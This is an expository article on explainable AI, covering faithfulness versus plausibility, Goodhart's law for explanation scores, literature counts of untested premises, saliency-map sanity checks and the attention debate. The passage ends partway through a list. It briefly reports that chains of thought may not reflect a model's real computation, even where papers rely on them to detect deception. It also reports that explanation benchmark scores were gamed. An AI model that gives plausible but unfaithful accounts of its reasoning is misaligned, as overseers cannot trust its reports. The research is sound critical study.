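# Untested assumptions in explainable AI: critiques from Goodhart's law and from false premises

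## What explainable AI promises and what it assumes

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods for showing people how or why an AI model produced its outputs. The model might score loan applications, sort X-ray images or power a chatbot. For about a decade, critics have argued that much of this research relies on assumptions few researchers have checked, such as that an explanation that makes sense to a reader also describes the model accurately.

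Demand for such methods comes from the difficulty of seeing how modern systems reach their results. Many early AI programs followed symbolic rules, so they could print the steps of their inference as a kind of explanation. Modern models learn from data instead. Training a neural network adjusts a very large number of numerical settings, few of which have a meaning that a person could look up. Anyone can observe the inputs and outputs, but how the model gets from one to the other remains obscure, so researchers call it a black box. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that this obscurity depends on the observer, since a model can be opaque to its own developers, to experts in the field it serves, or to laypeople who receive its output.

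### Why people ask for explanations

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, collected researchers' reasons for wanting models they could interpret. Some wanted grounds for trust. Others hoped to find causes in their data, check that a model would still work under new conditions, give human decision-makers more information, or detect discrimination. In one of his examples, a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had kept them alive. An explanation might have exposed this problem, which a test of accuracy on similar records would not have revealed.

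Lipton argued that people ask for explanations when a model's training objective, usually accuracy on held-back data, differs from what they care about in practice. But he also found that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, and that papers called models interpretable without saying in what sense. He found trust ambiguous too. If trust means confidence that a model will predict well, measured accuracy already supplies it and an explanation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, an explanation could provide that feeling and do no other good. He asked researchers who offer explanations to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanations meet it.

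### The DARPA programme

In August 2016, two months after Lipton's paper appeared, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited bids for a programme that took up an existing name, explainable AI, and gave the field much of its direction. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the aim of letting end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An end user here is someone who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue when many are false alarms. Trust has to be appropriate because trusting every alert would serve the analyst no better than ignoring them all. The later literature speaks of calibrated reliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when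 it is wrong.

DARPA outlined three strategies. Researchers could alter deep learning so that networks learn features people recognise, use models with a simpler or more causal structure, or treat any model as a black box and experiment on it to infer an approximate model that people can read. For the third strategy, DARPA suggested that story generation might help to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such an explanation can satisfy readers even if it doesn't match what the system computed. DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, which researchers still dispute.

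DARPA's explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists the agency's proposed measures of success, which were users' ratings of clarity and usefulness, their mental model of the system, their performance at a task, whether they trusted the system appropriately, and, for extra credit, whether they could find and correct its errors. All of these measures assess the user, and none compares an explanation directly with what the model computed. The closest is the part of the mental-model test in which users predict what the system will do, since a badly wrong account of the system should lead to bad predictions.

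According to Afroogh and colleagues, the programme turned scattered work into a formal research enterprise and brought post-hoc explanation methods into the mainstream. These methods use a separate procedure, applied after training, to explain a model that is not understandable by design. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the same year, which gave companies a legal reason to want such methods.

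### The main types of explanation

Six kinds of explanation come up again and again in the literature.

- A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers build to imitate a complex one and then read in its place. LIME, a widely known method from 2016, fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input.
- A feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or an entry on a form, a score for its importance to the output.
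- A saliency map is a feature attribution shown as a heat map over an image or a text. Lipton cautioned that it holds only locally: move one pixel and the map may look very different.
- Attention weights are numbers inside many language models that set how strongly the processing of one word draws on each of the others. Researchers have often displayed them as though they were importance scores.
- A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer.
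- A description of internal states puts into words what a model represents partway through its computation. Its raw material is an activation, the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one point.

Attention weights and chains of thought come from the model itself, so they can seem more trustworthy than explanations from a separate surrogate model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against that inference and argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other. Their example is attention, which researchers first took to be interpretable and later came to doubt.

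### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a bank's scoring model refuses someone a loan, and a separate program drafts a letter giving the reason as debts too high for the applicant's income. Both the applicant and the bank's staff find this sensible. But the model marked the application down because of the applicant's postal district. The debts played no part, and the model would have refused the same person without them.

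The letter is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show that the two can vary independently. If an explanation stays the same word for word while the system behind it is replaced with one that decides differently, the explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful, so no single score can capture both qualities. The bank's equivalent would be installing a new scoring model without changing the letters.

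Credit law in the United States already requires reasons to be faithful, even when they are not very plausible. Lenders must disclose their main reasons for refusing credit, and under the official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender whose system scored the age of the applicant's car has to disclose that, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with creditworthiness.

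European law also requires explanations to be readable. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form that lets her understand which of her data the system used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far the result would have changed if their data had been different.

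We can also use that suggestion to test the bank's letter, by lowering the applicant's debts on the form, running the model again and seeing whether the score improves as the letter implies. Researchers call this an intervention, which means changing an input or an internal state to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. It is a real test because the explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general condition that a check must be able to refute an explanation as well as support it. A survey that asks applicants whether the letter seemed reasonable does not meet this condition, at least for faithfulness.

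In practice the line is less sharp than the bank's letter suggests. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that explanations are almost never unique. A rejected applicant might have got the loan with either a higher income or a longer work history, so either explanation would be true. A complete account of the model would be unreadable, so every readable account leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. They still consider it dangerous to confuse faithfulness with plausibility. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case,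 because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use proxies for faithfulness. These proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so verdicts can vary from one task or model to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as an open validation problem. Many of the proxies are proxy scores, automatic numbers that stand in for the quality of an explanation. These scores are easy to compute and rank, which exposes them to a second problem.

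### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It calls what one wants the goal, G, and what one measures the proxy, M. The first three examples below are invented.

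- Regressional: an imperfect proxy is partly noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. A laboratory that tries fifty explanation methods and publishes the top scorer has probably picked one that is less faithful than its score suggests.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range and loses touch with it at the extremes. Among everyday explanations the clearer ones may also be the more accurate, yet the clearest explanation possible could be a single sentence that omits nearly everything the model did.
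- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Short explanations may tend to be faithful because simple models produce them, but cutting down the explanation of a complex model will not make it faithful.
- Adversarial: someone with aims of their own exploits the proxy. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, played this part on purpose and raised a model's explanation scores dramatically without altering its predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs.

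In the regressional case, M = G + noise, where M is an explanation's score and G is its quality. Suppose that quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and have the same variance. An explanation that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point above average in quality. Choosing by score still helps, but the expected gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

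*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation for errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, and pushing the score higher does harm. The distribution of errors in explanation scores determines whether they behave in the mild way or the harmful way, and a leaderboard does not show that distribution.

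### Two kinds of critique

Critics of explainable AI make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that a premise is false or untested. If readers' satisfaction never tracked faithfulness, satisfaction surveys were never evidence of it, however honestly researchers used them. Afroogh and colleagues mainly make this complaint, and trace the field's troubles partly to five false assumptions.

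The other complaint is that a measure fails once people optimise it. The premise behind a score may be roughly true at first, and the score could pass a fair test, yet mean little a few years later because developers have tuned their systems to it. An experiment can test an unexamined premise, but a measure under this pressure needs repeated checks against something developers are not optimising. Lipton warned in 2016 that researchers who tuned explanations to please people might end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". His warning involves both complaints, because it is false to assume that pleasing explanations are true, and optimising them to please people widens the gap between the two.

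How often researchers test their premises at all is a factual matter that comes before any verdict on them. The premises that carry most of the weight are these:

1. An explanation that convinces people is a true account of the model.
2. Importance scores show which parts of the input the model relied on.
3. A high proxy score means a good explanation, and goes on meaning it when researchers compete for the score.
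4. The reasoning that a language model writes out explains how it reached its answer.
5. Descriptions of a model's internal states report what those states contain.
6. Explanations help people to follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.
7. An explanation of a complex model can be readable and faithful at the same time.

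## How often explanation research tests its premises

Most of the evidence that researchers have left these premises untested comes from reviews that count how many papers on explanation contain a definition, a test of faithfulness or a study with users. Reviewers agree that most papers do not test explanations on people, and that a large minority at leading conferences do not claim to check faithfulness. These counts do not show that nobody has tested the premises, because a single paper could have tested a premise that the others did not.

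### Recent papers at machine-learning conferences

The most detailed recent count began with a 2023 workshop on uses of explainable AI. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that the organisers asked for papers about applications but received few. Several of them set out to see whether the wider field had the same gap. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, searched for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability" in abstracts from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), mostly from 2023 and 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept the papers whose authors claimed mainly to study explainability, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 that remained.

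In 77% of the papers, the authors claimed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% claimed to define explainability or interpretability formally, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, and 11% claimed to have run a user study.

These figures describe what the papers claim, and Moshkovitz and colleagues did not ask the model to judge the quality of the experiments. Some papers among the 56% may have checked their explanations with a proxy score without testing the score itself. Half of the papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, so some researchers in the other 44% may have considered faithfulness and decided that it needed no test. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept that reason.

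Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). From a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 96%, and 25 checks spread over 20 questions give almost no information about the model's accuracy on any one question. Even with a 12% error rate, a clear majority of papers would still present new methods, but errors matter more for rare features such as user studies. If the model wrongly identified a user study in one paper out of ten, the measured rate would be about 10% even if no paper contained one. The model could also have missed real studies. The rates are similar across conferences, but that doesn't rule out a systematic mistake, which would affect each conference about equally.

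### Tests on people

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. In a third of them, the only evidence was a few examples that looked reasonable. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, read the papers on 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the result.

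Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported a far lower figure. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature, and searched them for signs of tests on people. The search picked out 253 papers. They read those and found that 128, about 0.7% of the original set, contained such a test.

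| Count | Papers | Who classified them | Share that tested explanations on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 new methods, 2014–2020 | Human readers | 22% |
| Keane and colleagues | 100 counterfactual methods, up to 2021 | Human readers | 25% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers, mostly 2023–2024 | Language model | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers over about a decade | Keyword search, then human readers | 0.7% |

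The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that reported "a user study with forty participants" unless the abstract also contained one of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The other three counts are all higher than that. Part of the gap may be real, since Scopus covers far more than the leading conferences, but the 0.7% is better treated as a lower bound than as an estimate.

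The two surveys also covered different conferences, so the difference between 22% and 11% does not show a decline in user studies. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision and on language, where user studies seem to be more common. When Moshkovitz and colleagues ran their procedure on small samples from two of those conferences in 2025, they found user studies in 19% and 20% of papers. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they acknowledge that user studies are more common. Within the years that Nauta and colleagues covered, the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%, while purely anecdotal papers became less common.

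Tests on people may still be poor. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of their 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Of the 100 counterfactual methods, user studies had compared only seven with another method. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whether or not they are correct.

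Automatic tests have a similar weakness. Nauta and colleagues found that 58% of the papers they reviewed contained some quantitative evaluation. The two properties measured most often were coherence, which is their term for plausibility and means agreement with what people already know and believe, and how well an explanation accounts for the model's outputs. Researchers measured correctness, the review's term for faithfulness, less often than either. Of the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one property, often coherence. Anyone who treats a high coherence score as evidence that an explanation is true assumes the first premise instead of testing it.

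### Papers that depend on written reasoning

A different kind of count asks how many papers would be in trouble if a premise turned out to be false. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the arXiv repository, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. They sorted the papers by how much each depended on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning:

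- Level 0: the authors make no claim about interpretability.
- Level 1: they call the chain interpretable or transparent in passing, and deleting the word would change nothing of substance.
- Level 2: they present the chain to people as an explanation, but no other part of the work depends on it.
- Level 3: part of their method treats the chain as an account of what the model did.
- Level 4: they rely on the chain for safety, for instance to detect deception, or argue that a system is fit for use because its reasoning is visible.

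A medical assistant that shows doctors its chain of thought would be at level 2. If its developers also read the chain to find out why a diagnosis went wrong, it would be at level 3. The classifier had to choose between the upper and lower levels by identifying which of a paper's claims would be false if chains of thought turned out not to reflect the model's computation.

By this measure, 21.7% of the papers were at level 3 (18.6%) or level 4 (3.1%). The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13. Barez and colleagues found no decline over the period, although evidence of unfaithful chains of thought had been accumulating since 2023.

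The classifier was again a language model, GPT-4o, which read excerpts of at most 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's answers, and the two were within one level of each other 80% of the time. This standard is lenient, because the one-level difference between 2 and 3 decides whether a paper counts. GPT-4o put ten of the 100 papers at level 3 or 4 when the person did not. In a random sample of 100, GPT-4o should place about 22 papers at those levels, so the person seems to have rejected nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that the chains explained anything. The true share could be closer to one in eight than one in five, unless GPT-4o also missed many papers that belonged at level 3 or 4.

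The figures for medicine, autonomous systems and law are more reliable in one respect, because Barez and colleagues added more automated and manual checks for them. But the numbers are small and can change between versions of the paper. In the first version, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted 244 of 1,000 papers. The figure for medicine was 16 of 42 in that version and hardly changed in the next, while the figure for autonomous systems fell from 17 of 27 to 14 of 37.

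Researchers can also build on a chain of thought and test its faithfulness in the same paper, and the 21.7% figure does not separate those who did from those who did not. A smaller count gives some idea of the balance between using chain of thought and studying it. Among 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal, Barez and colleagues found 20 that used chain of thought as the explanation itself, 81 that used it as a component of their method, and 5 that studied it.

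### Untested in one paper, tested in another

Researchers who use an established explanation method may not test its premises because they trust that someone already has, just as few people test a thermometer before taking a temperature. If so, the lack of a test in their paper is weak evidence that the premises are untested.

Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, read 187 papers that applied AI to a practical problem, added a post-hoc explanation method and called the model explainable. In 152 of them (81%), the authors did not evaluate the explanations at all, even though a case study would have counted as an evaluation. Of these, 92 used SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method with a ready-made software library. Their authors could say that testing SHAP was other people's job, but Mainali and Weber answer that such methods perform very differently from one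 application to another, so a good result elsewhere does not carry over. It does not carry over automatically, but how much does depends on how similar the models, the data and the purpose are, which a count of papers cannot measure.

Researchers who propose a new method have less excuse for not testing it, because nobody else can have tested it yet. The 44% of conference papers that claimed no test of faithfulness are therefore more troubling than the 81%.

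Counts of new methods also tend to omit papers that contain dedicated tests. Nauta and colleagues excluded 49 papers from their percentages because those papers applied or evaluated existing methods instead of introducing one. The number of such papers rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020. In medicine alone, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers that evaluated explanations with users, 80 of them from 2019 or later. The conferences that contributed most included CHI and IUI, which specialise in human-computer interaction. Neither was among the three conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted.

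Several papers may have tested a premise carefully even though most have not. If those tests supported the premise, the lack of tests in the other papers is harmless. If they did not, critics have a different and more serious complaint, which is that researchers kept relying on the premise after others had found that it failed.

### What practitioners do and what they report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who use these methods. According to Srinivas, they wondered whether companies or applied fields had valuable applications that researchers weren't seeing. The survey tested this only weakly, because 24 of the 34 people whose answers they analysed worked in universities and only six in industry.

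Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they had checked that their explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge. This was the most common method, and it too mainly tests plausibility. Twelve had used a quantitative measure and four a user study. Eight (23.5%) had not checked at all. Three of these eight were unsure whether their explanations were correct, and the other five assumed theirs were correct because the explanations matched their expectations. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

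Yet most of them were satisfied. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, eleven said they had helped moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

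Some of this satisfaction may be well founded even where nobody checked whether the explanations were faithful. Eighteen of the 34 respondents wanted explanations to help debug or improve a model. If a misleading saliency map leads someone to a real bug, they can still confirm the bug directly and fix it. But 20 respondents wanted explanations to increase trust, which a false explanation can do as well as a true one.

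## Whether a convincing explanation is a true one

People who read an explanation can compare it with their own idea of how to do the task, but not with the model's computation, which they cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell from reading an explanation whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg reject scoring explanations against human annotations for a similar reason. If annotators mark the words in a film review that ought to decide its rating, they record how people would rate the film. A model that gets the rating wrong has probably used other words, so a faithful explanation of its mistake would differ from the annotations and score badly.

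DARPA proposed measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions. False explanations can pass this test, even though it looks more objective. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that explains its output by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when its output is right, and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the system gets 80 out of 100 right, users who accept every answer score 80, while users who learn to reverse any answer that comes with highlighted punctuation score 100. The highlights help users spot wrong answers, but they never accurately describe the system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the case is extreme. Still, users will do better whenever sensible-looking explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones,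 whether or not the explanations are faithful.

An explanation can meet the usual standard of faithfulness and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined systems in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor gives an answer after seeing only those words. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by picking words near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative". Readers would then look for the reason in the words when it lay in their position. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess such systems' decisions from the positions alone. On film reviews, it scored 69% for one system and 54% for another,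 against 50% for random guessing. This does not prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design prevented them from doing so.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

If people cannot recognise a faithful explanation, researchers need indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in the literature rely on three assumptions, and left later researchers to decide whether those assumptions hold. Each assumption has fairly simple counterexamples.

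The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, researchers can reject an explanation method that gives different explanations for two models that always agree. They can also test an explanation by checking whether a surrogate model gives the same outputs as the original, or whether people who read the explanation can predict what the model will do. But two programs can always agree and still work differently. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one program might add them one at a time while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. A faithful method would have to explain these programs differently, and researchers who relied on the assumption would wrongly reject it. They would also wrongly accept the formula as an explanation of the first program, because it predicts every answer correctly even though the program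 doesn't use it.

The prediction assumption holds that a single model decides similar inputs alike if and only if it reasons about them in much the same way. Researchers who accept it can reject an explanation method if its explanations change when they alter an image slightly and the model's output stays the same. This test is harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a very small amount. The assumption can also fail. A bank's model might look at debts if an applicant earns less than €30,000 and at employment history otherwise. Suppose it refuses two applicants who are alike except that one earns €29,900 and the other €30,100. It refuses them for different reasons, so a faithful explanation should change between them.

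The linearity assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It allows a heat map to count as faithful, and it underlies tests that delete the highlighted words to see whether the output changes. The assumption fails for a phrase like "not bad". On its own, "bad" pushes a review towards a negative rating, but after "not" it helps to make the rating mildly positive, so no single score can describe what "bad" contributes.

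These assumptions may hold well enough for many models and inputs. But when an explanation fails one of the tests, the explanation or the assumption could be wrong, and the test result alone does not show which.

### Destroying what the model learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, relied on a weaker assumption. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They tested for this change in two ways on image classifiers.

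In one test they randomised the network's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. They computed a saliency map for an image, replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then worked down through the network until every layer was random, comparing each new map with the original by eye and with several similarity scores. The largest network, trained on photographs from the ImageNet collection, took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest unchanged.

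In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, though it could only guess on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue, for example, that if an explanation of CT scans stayed the same with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

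| Method | What it computes for each part of the image | Map after randomising the weights | Map after shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a tiny change there would change the output | Changed | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | How strongly a region drives the output, measured at a late layer | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, leaving out negative values on the way back through the network | No change | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |
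| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients | One or more gradients multiplied by the pixel's value | Looked similar, but positive and negative scores no longer matched | Signs changed, but the object's shape remained |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and Guided Backprop, did not change after weight randomisation either.

The mixed results in the last row show most clearly why looking at a map is a poor test. In the Integrated Gradients map for one photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. Yet the rank correlation between the old and new scores, counting positive and negative scores separately, had dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline came from the photograph, because these methods multiply by the pixel values and so produce a noisy copy of the image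 even when the gradients are random. The effect is stronger with handwritten digits, because the background pixels are zero and only the digit can show up.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that traces outlines without a trained model. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like the maps from Guided Backprop. An edge detector would highlight a bird's outline too, so a viewer who sees that outline in a saliency map can't conclude from it that the network recognised the bird by its shape. Some saliency maps stayed convincing even after the network had lost everything it had learned, which is strong evidence against judging them by eye.

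### Objections to the randomisation checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had distorted the results of the checks. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network's map may highlight it. The correct map for a trained network would highlight it too, and the two maps could then match even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

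Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map had to differ from a random network's. In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. Guided Backprop now highlighted the relevant object, as the plain gradient did, and its maps looked different from a random network's.

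So Guided Backprop does not ignore the model entirely. However, Yona and Greenfeld accept that on ordinary digit images, its maps for trained and random networks are nearly the same. That may be harmless if the digit is the right thing to highlight, but a developer still learns little from such a map about what the network has learned. They also conclude that if both methods pass a careful version of the check, it gives no reason to prefer one of them and may be too weak to be of much use.

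In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) objected to using the checks to rank methods, with the least similar maps ranked best. They proved that maps of unrelated random noise do extremely well on this measure, because one factor in the usual similarity score depends on how much two maps vary together, which is zero on average for independent noise. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which could partly explain why they do well.

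Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. Randomising from the output end leaves the layers near the input intact until late in the process. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after. Many networks also have shortcuts that copy signals past a layer, which limits how much randomising that layer changes the output. Strong signals also tend to remain strong. One of their theorems concerns two groups of units, equal in size, that feed into a unit with random weights. If one group is at least ten times as active as the other and its contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

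Several members of this team had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that does poorly on the checks, but their argument about noise is mathematical and does not depend on who made it. Their argument about intact layers does not cover the last step of the original test, when the whole network is random. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Guided Backprop's maps had not changed even then. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, but they recommend using the check only to detect whether there is any effect, not to compare methods by its size.

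Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages the maps from 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. The other drops the comparison between maps and asks whether the map becomes more disordered once the whole network is random. Its score is

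(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before,

where entropy measures how evenly the importance scores spread over their range. A positive score means that the map became more complex, as one would expect if it depended on what the network had learned.

Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on four combinations of network and image collection. The rankings changed considerably between the original test and the entropy version, and Guided Backprop moved above the gradient methods that had beaten it in 2018. No method was consistently best. In some settings a map of random scores, included as a baseline, ranked above GradCAM, LRP or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), though by small margins. They also rated the tests' reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74.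 The repairs helped somewhat, but not enough to justify choosing a method based on one of these scores.

All ten methods changed to some degree, so they all pass the yes-or-no version that Binder and colleagues recommend. The check has some value as a minimum standard because an edge detector would fail it, but random noise would pass, so passing is very weak evidence that a map is faithful. It is also fairly easy to make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) appeared only seven months after the original paper and made existing methods pass with a small modification.

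Some researchers still read too much into a passed randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". Low similarity cannot support that conclusion, because noise would produce it too. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), on reading a model's neurons, uses randomised controls more cautiously, requiring a measurement to pass them before anyone interprets it.

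### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption that a word with a high attention weight influenced the model's output. The assumption is natural because the weights come from the model itself. The tests were mainly on recurrent networks, which process a text in order and carry information along, so their internal record of each word also reflects the words around it.

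Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as two other measures of importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving a word out. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler network that does not mix information between words. Mixing therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement. A weight that appears to belong to one word may apply to information from the whole sentence, which also gives reason to doubt the linearity assumption.

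Next they changed only the network's attention weights. For one film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the network had put high weight on "waste" and given the film a score of 0.01, meaning very negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep the output nearly the same, and found a set that emphasised "was". They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score, so a heat map that highlights either word is misleading. Results were similar for many other texts. The main exception was medical records that the network classified as showing diabetes. In those records, a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

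Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the experiments with altered weights. The parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any network would produce the replacements. The average film review in the data has 179 words and punctuation marks, and a great many different sets of 179 weights can give the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that people offer attention as one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

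They proposed four tests of their own. They used F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, to score how well a model classified texts.

- They gave every word equal weight. On two sets of news articles this made almost no difference (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them), so attention was doing little there and they left those sets out. On the diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
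- They retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For records without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.
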